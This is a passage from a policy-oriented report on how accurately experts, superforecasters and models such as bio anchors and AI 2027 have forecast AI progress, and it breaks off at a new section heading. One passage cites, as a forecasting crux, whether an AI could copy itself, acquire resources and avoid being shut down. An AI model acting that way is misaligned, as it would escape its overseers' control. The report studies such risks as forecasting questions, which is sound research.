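Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities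 that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Another group forecast AI progress much more accurately over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

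| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
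| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the tests, and the largest error was 20 percentage points. The table makes the task look slightly harder than it was, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. Even so, forecasting 40 per cent meant correctly expecting another year of rapid progress.

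The respondents' forecasts of dangerous capabilities were less accurate. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that the respondents underestimated how much AI could help a non-expert, but the question was about how a company would rate its own product. The randomised trial of laboratory novices described earlier found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, so the respondents may have misjudged OpenAI's caution more than the danger.

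The enthusiasts and the superforecasters made their forecasts under different conditions, so comparing their results doesn't show that enthusiasts forecast AI better. The enthusiasts predicted one year ahead, after two years of rapid improvement that everyone had seen, while the tournament's participants predicted up to three years ahead from 2022. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later.

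### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for three years, so it can show how their views change. It began with about 340 experts (including computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For many questions, panellists give a central estimate and a range, and explain their reasoning in writing.

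Several of the panel's median forecasts are already out of date. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

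The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader noted under the institute's post that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so 33 per cent meant five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to about two solved problems. That was clearly too low, but so few problems are a poor basis for saying that AI progressed five years in a few weeks.

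The FrontierMath mathematics test gives stronger evidence. In 2025 only 23 per cent of LEAP's experts expected AI to reach the top of the test by the end of 2030. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

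### Extending a trend

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides the trend that forecasters now use most. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, which range from seconds to many hours. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at the chosen rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, not that the model works for three hours.

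In the spring of 2026, when the longest 80 per cent time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, LEAP's panellists forecast what it would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The forecasts may still prove correct, but most of the increase they predicted for the year had already happened by then.

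The panellists' longer forecasts also imply a slowdown. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. They may be right, since trends do slow down, but an official who uses those dates should ask the panel what it expects to cause the slowdown.

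Small differences in the assumed pace make a large difference to more ambitious forecasts. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), puts the recent doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. Here is when a model would reach a working month of about 167 hours, starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026:

- The horizon must double 5.8 times, because 3.1 × 2^5.8 ≈ 170.
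- If it doubles every 4.2 months, this takes about 24 months, until the spring of 2028.
- If it doubles every seven months, this takes about 40 months, until the autumn of 2029.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date depends on whether the fast trend continues for two years and whether performance on tidy software tasks carries over to research, where goals are vague and results can't be scored automatically.

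### When the test runs out

A trend in test scores also stops being a useful guide when models near the highest score the test allows. That limit is often below 100 per cent because some questions have errors in the answer key or the marking. Scores then level off even if the models' abilities keep improving. Forecasters will predict scores that are too high if they extend the earlier trend, and too little progress if they extend the flat part.

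Forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in the table above, and the result was 80.9. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it thought only 5 to 10 per cent were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those audited, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole test, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as little as 84 per cent, so faulty tests may explain much of the gap between the forecast and the result.

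METR's measure has no maximum score, but it needs tasks long enough for models to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Claude Mythos's horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had already reached that limit. METR cannot tell whether the 50 per cent trend is speeding up or slowing down until it has longer tasks. These are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

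Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years of release. Researchers replace them with harder tests, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so forecasters have to start again with a short series of scores. A rule that takes effect at a particular test score is likely to still be in force after researchers have replaced the test.

### Forecasts that were too high

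So far, most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities have been underestimates. Forecasts of how people would use and react to AI have included both overestimates and underestimates. The AI Digest respondents expected concern about technology to increase about fivefold in a year, but it rose by about half. Earlier forecasts about radiologists and jobs were wrong partly because forecasters assumed that employers would quickly automate whatever machines could do.

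Company leaders have made the same mistake about their own industry. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, his company, Anthropic, reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Adoption was very fast but still slower than Amodei had forecast, even though Anthropic makes the tool, employs people who want to use it, and had more reason to hurry than most other firms.

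Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The three companies' sales came to nearly twice what the AI Digest respondents had forecast, even though those respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone. Epoch AI considers whether they misread the question or started from an old figure, and finds that neither explains the whole gap. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Sales show that customers are willing to pay for AI, but they are weak evidence of its effects on productivity or employment, and very few forecasts of those effects have reached their target dates. Forecasters also have less data on these effects, because nobody measures them as often or as precisely as AI's test scores.

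### AGI timelines

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

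The newest results appeared in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main dates. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined answers give a 50 per cent chance of the event happening.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
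|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of tests, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a plumber. Researchers who had thought the matter through could not hold both views. An official who quotes one date could have quoted a very different one by choosing the other question.

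Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years. By comparison, the forecast date for machines doing every task has never moved by more than 12 years from one survey to the next. AI Impacts uses both forms each time, so framing probably does not explain the trend towards earlier dates, but its effect does show that people do not hold these estimates firmly.

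Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' review, so its survey figures need checking. Its dates of 2047 and 2116, and the 13-year shift it reports since the 2022 survey, match the published paper on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts originally reported a figure of 37 years for 2022, which gives 2059 and makes the shift 12 years. The review also calls the 2023 survey the most recent, which is no longer true.

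The new survey's answers also predate most of the advances described above, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10 per cent. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

Some of the surveys' nearer forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would translate languages better than people by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026. Language models could write passable essays by early 2023, about three years early. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Companies now hand much larger parts of AI research to their models,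 so this has very probably happened early too.

Older predictions are another reason for caution. For *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong. This is weak evidence about careful surveys, because people who publish dates are unusual and many of these dates came from passing remarks. Still, the AI Impacts respondents of 2024 also put human-level AI about 18 years away.

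In LEAP's 2026 forecast, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, a widely quoted figure that many readers will take as firmer than it is. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 date assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the two medians is a rough method, but it suggests a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050, and an even chance by the late 2050s. The superforecasters' median, on the same condition, was 2047.

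The institute itself misreported a LEAP result. It announced that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose this scenario as the best description of 2030, not how likely it was. The institute issued a correction after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

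The forecasting website Metaculus gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for a stronger version that includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues describe a long shift towards earlier dates on Metaculus, and argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, markets and forecasting models based on computing power all moved the same way. But the people behind these methods read one another's work, so the methods are less independent than this argument implies. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has also moved later since 2025, while AI models have mostly beaten expectations.

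The question itself may be part of the explanation. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and explore all of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The contest that Metaculus used to define the Turing test no longer takes place. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when someone will run the tests, and the median date alone does not show whether they also expect slower progress.

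### From short forecasts to long ones

Forecasters' accuracy on smaller questions may not help to choose between these dates. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence that skill does not carry over to long-term forecasts, because most participants were similarly accurate and 38 questions is a small sample. Still, nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to decide between a 3 per cent risk of extinction and a 0.38 per cent one.

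Forecasts are likely to be less accurate the further ahead they look, partly because errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's time horizon doubles every 4.2 months and another thinks every seven. After six months their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, and a single new model could make either look right. After five years they differ by a factor of about 50.

Long forecasts also depend on questions that hardly affect short ones, such as whether AI will speed up AI research, whether money and electricity will run out, and whether systems that score well on tests will also do useful work. People who answer these questions differently can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

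The questions that resolve first are also not typical. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that in ForecastBench, a test of AI systems as forecasters, the questions settled so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the same problem affects human forecasters' records, because early scores favor people who are good at extending a well-measured series.

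### Which forecasts a policymaker can use

Policymakers can rely on pooled forecasts of test scores up to about a year ahead, if the test still leaves room for higher scores, and should compare them with a simple extension of the trend. The 2025 results suggest allowing for errors of 10 to 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough for deciding which abilities a government laboratory should prepare to test next year. Looking at the forecasters' upper estimates as well as the median would be sensible, since the large errors on capability have mostly been underestimates.

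The record of forecasts two or three years ahead gives more reason to act early than to wait, because a low probability from respected forecasters is not much reassurance. Suppose a minister in 2022 had needed to prepare for an AI that could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025, and preparation was justified at any probability above 5 per cent. She would have prepared if she had relied on the specialists' forecast of 8.6 per cent, but not if she had relied on the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent. However, the bias towards underestimating AI comes from a few years of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who have noticed it may overcorrect.

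Median forecast dates more than about five years away are not reliable enough to determine when a programme should start or end. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, LEAP's median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. A policy that makes sense only if AGI arrives near one date in that range is therefore risky. Policymakers can still use the range to rule out plans that depend on AGI being impossible before 2040 or certain by 2030.

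Even one year ahead, forecasts of AI adoption and economic effects are less accurate than forecasts of test scores, and they have been both too high and too low. Governments can compensate by collecting better data on how firms use AI and what happens to their workers, which would also give forecasters data to extrapolate from.

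## Does publishing the reasoning behind a forecast get its errors corrected?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 yet, so judging it now means examining its reasoning. Forecasters who publish their data, formulas and code let outsiders do this, and hope they will find the mistakes. Two well-known AI forecasts and one experiment suggest that outsiders do find errors, including large ones. But the checking has depended heavily on volunteers and has mostly not resolved the deepest disagreements.

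### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. The result was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), in which TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and used biology to get a range of answers:

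- A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ operations, the starting point for the lowest estimate.
- Evolution also had to produce the brain. All the computation that animals' nervous systems performed along the way comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, the highest estimate.
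- Between these are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differ mainly in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well.
- Another estimate uses the size of the human genome as a guide to how many parameters a network needs.

Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the weights added up to 90 per cent, and that she reserved the other 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would rise, and used these forecasts to estimate the year when somebody could afford each amount of computation.

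A simplified example with round numbers shows how this produces a date. Suppose a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and buys twice as many every 2.5 years. By 2050 it buys 4.1 × 10²⁰, so a developer with $100 billion can perform 4.1 × 10³¹. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every three years, this is equivalent to 4.2 × 10³⁴ operations using 2020 methods. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 is then the total probability assigned to requirements below that number. Cotra's own calculation gave about a 15 per cent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

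Cotra made the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) easy to challenge. She published the model's code and a tool that let readers see what values other people would put into it. In the report, she also warned of possible errors and asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media.

David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, was one of the first critics. He reviewed a draft in April 2020, but *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* became public only in September 2022. He objected mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of averaging over many hypotheses. If two estimates measure the same quantity, a statistician gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose one estimate is 10³⁰, give or take a factor of ten, and another is 10³⁶, give or take a factor of a thousand. A plain average of the exponents gives 10³³, but weighting by precision gives 10³⁰·⁶,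 about 250 times less. Cotra's approach makes more sense if the hypotheses are rivals and at most one is right, but readers cannot determine which description fits by checking the code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method, arguing that a machine might use computation so differently from a brain that estimates of the brain's computation are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. Hans Moravec's earlier forecasts lend this argument some support. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) nevertheless says forecasts of this kind have a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. That assessment is generous,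 since AGI has not arrived and the project is comparing old forecasts with its own expectations.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on the same report, finds that Cotra's assumptions have mostly held up better than her challengers' but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Much of the error probably came from underestimating the pace of progress. In the example above, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about today's central estimate, a developer with the same $100 billion could afford the same requirement in 2031, 19 years earlier. Cotra had published her slower rate, so anyone could have disputed it in 2020, but the best evidence that it was too slow came later. Later evidence also changed the forecast from a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that built on hers. It originally predicted AGI in 2040, and the AI Futures Project reports that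 newer data on computing and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 to about 35 per cent. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would count as transformative, and systems had improved faster than she expected. Outside criticism contributed to her thinking, but nobody had found a single mistake that explained the change.

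The effect on Open Philanthropy's grants is hard to establish. The foundation wanted the forecast to guide its spending, and by Alexander's account it had perhaps most of the money in the field. But Cotra wrote that the report did not represent the foundation's institutional view, and no public record seems to connect a particular grant to her forecast. Without such a record, it is impossible to tell how the error in the median affected the grants, or whether the revision redirected any money.

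### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The group reported almost a million visitors within weeks. One of the story's technical appendices, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as a system that can do any of the company's coding work, running as far more copies than the company has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

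The simpler of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

The result also depends on whether the doublings speed up. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, their central figures give these waiting times, before the model allows for AI speeding up research:

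| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10 per cent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Their second method began with a forecast of when AI would match the best human on the research tasks in RE-Bench. They then added guesses for how long AI would take to cope with large codebases, work without feedback and close other gaps between a test and a real job.

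The two methods gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028. His overall median was 2030, because he thought the models left out more factors that would slow progress than factors that would speed it up. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028, and the overall median of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch was 2033. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these medians. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, which is compatible with later medians, but they did not explain this on the website until November 2025.

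### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The timeline model had only about 300 lines of code, and titotal went through its equations in their spare time.

The most productive test was to run the model backwards. The model multiplies the pace of AI research by a factor that rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. When it was run back to 2022, the factor fell well below 1, which would mean that AI tools made researchers slower than they would have been without AI. The model also implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the benefit from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent.

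titotal blamed a badly chosen equation, but Lifland recognised a coding mistake. He had meant the gain above 1 to grow at a steady rate, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the gain should have been √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, which makes the factor 1.87. The code instead applied the steady growth to the whole factor and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. It therefore greatly exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting this moved the median nine months later.

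Publishing code helps only if somebody with the right skills spends days on it. The authors said that "hundreds" of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, though some saw only parts of it, and the bug was still there afterward. Another reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, looked at the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

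titotal also found problems in the argument and presentation. The table shows what became of the main ones.

| Problem | Who found it | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| The code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research | titotal | Corrected it |
| The authors cited shorter delays before release as a sign of accelerating progress, though such delays can make steady progress look faster | titotal | Dropped the argument |
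| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own guesses | titotal | Explained this in the text and left RE-Bench out of the next model |
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | titotal | Added real model runs to the graph |
| The code for that graph sped up the wrong quantity | The authors, months later | Published a corrected curve and apologised |
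| The superexponential trend had too much weight | titotal | Disagreed, and now think it had too little |

The critic also made mistakes. titotal said the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, but withdrew the accusation when they pointed to the table that contained it.

The authors had promised to pay people who found errors, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) reports that correcting everything the two had raised, and a few smaller points of the authors' own, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. With Lifland's parameters, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Lifland had first replied that the critique would not move the median significantly, but later edited his comment to say that it might.

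Corrections that took $1,000 in prizes and some unpaid weekends moved a prominent forecast by 27 months. This is a strong argument for publishing code, but it is worrying that the corrections depended on two people choosing to look. Sarma and colleagues recommend that influential AI forecasting models get the kind of adversarial testing that climate and economic models receive, from institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict. Such institutions could pay for a check before a forecast reaches a million people.

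### The argument over the curve

With a superexponential trend, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the doubling times add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The model therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in 45 months wherever it starts. titotal showed how odd this is with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. The curve would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only eight months later than if it had started at 15 minutes.

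The authors answered that if this test starts with a much weaker AI, it should also start with a much longer doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it does not show that real progress follows it.

They give two main reasons to expect doublings to speed up. First, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in finite time only by growing faster than an exponential. Second, they argue that long tasks depend on general skills like planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a one-month project has learned most of what it needs for a two-month one. titotal doubts the second argument, because an amateur with tutorials may finish a one-week job while a one-year job takes years of experience. AI developers also have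 far fewer examples of long projects to train models on.

Past data cannot be used to determine which of them is right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a few months. The authors agreed that many curves fit the data but still thought theirs was more plausible. Only results on much longer tasks than METR uses now could settle the disagreement.

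The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal objected most to people "basing life decisions" on it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people cannot avoid the question, because someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is assuming that it is far away. He added that "extreme uncertainty" does not specify a plan, since it could mean spreading probability evenly over the next thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people who run AI companies. Lifland is right that ignoring AGI is also an assumption, but an explicit model can make a guess look better supported than it is. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

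### Later revisions

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model, which had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 to 2028, with one that predicts 2032. The project attributes most of the change to a better account of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence about AI. The bug titotal found was in that part of the old model, and the project says the critique also helped in less direct ways. But most of the revision came from the project's own rebuilding of the model.

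Lifland then put his overall median for the full automation of coding in mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the new model gave with his parameters. In 2025 he had also allowed for unknown mistakes by choosing 2030 over his preferred model's December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks better. Forecasters can allow for undiscovered errors by widening their ranges and considering which way such errors usually push a forecast. In April 2026 Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved their dates earlier again, though not as early as the story's.

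The project also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It concluded in early 2026 that the progress it could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track. Most forecasters do less than this, but the authors graded their own work, and the scenario's best-known claims concern 2027 and later.

It is hard to find a government decision that the corrections changed. They would matter to an official who planned to act only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 reached 40 per cent, but not to one who would act at 5 per cent.

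### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not engaged with the arguments for long enough. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

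*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 11 participants who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

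Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if not, she would raise it to 29.7 per cent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by probability, must equal her present one: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The further apart the two estimates are, the more she expects to learn from the answer.

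The groups hardly converged:

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

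Even the fall from 25 to 20 per cent was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the gap, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, because they wanted real demonstrations of danger, and the concerned would worry less if several more years passed without it. Yet the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between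 a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many often-debated AI capabilities were even weaker cruxes.

Sceptics and the concerned both expected very capable AI this century and saw a large risk of terrible outcomes over a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about how fast change would come. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the concerned thought of the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. People can examine assumptions like these, but they can't correct them by reporting a bug.

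The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they are a poor sample of experts in general, and there was no comparison group that went eight weeks without the discussion. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has appeared in *Risk Analysis*, and the institute has published its code and the participants' anonymous forecasts so that others can check the calculations. The result fits Sarma and colleagues' observation that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

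No policy is known to have changed because of the project, but it gives officials a reason not to wait for the two sides to agree. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. That holds for a safeguard with minor downsides, but perhaps not for a policy as disruptive as stopping the development of advanced AI for years.

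### Tournaments and political views

Forecasting may do more to change people's minds when they expect their forecasts to be scored. In *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019), Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments moderated people's political views. A plausible reason is that scoring penalizes overconfidence. Someone who is sure that a policy will fail has to choose a probability, think about how she might be wrong, and accept a bad score if she is.

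Their evidence comes from politics, and moderate views are not necessarily more accurate. In the dispute over AI risk, the view at either extreme might be right. The participants in the adversarial collaboration also had much less reason to worry about being scored, because their main question was about 2100. Tournaments on AI could borrow the useful part by asking people on both sides for forecasts that resolve within a year or two, though the collaboration suggests that even answers to well-chosen questions would leave most of the gap between the two sides.

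## Do officials use forecasts when they have them?

The fullest record of whether officials use forecasts comes from the US Intelligence Community, the group of spy agencies and related offices. Between 2010 and 2020 it paid for two systems that collected probabilities from large crowds, mostly on foreign affairs, but analysts hardly cited either one.

### The prediction market and the tournament

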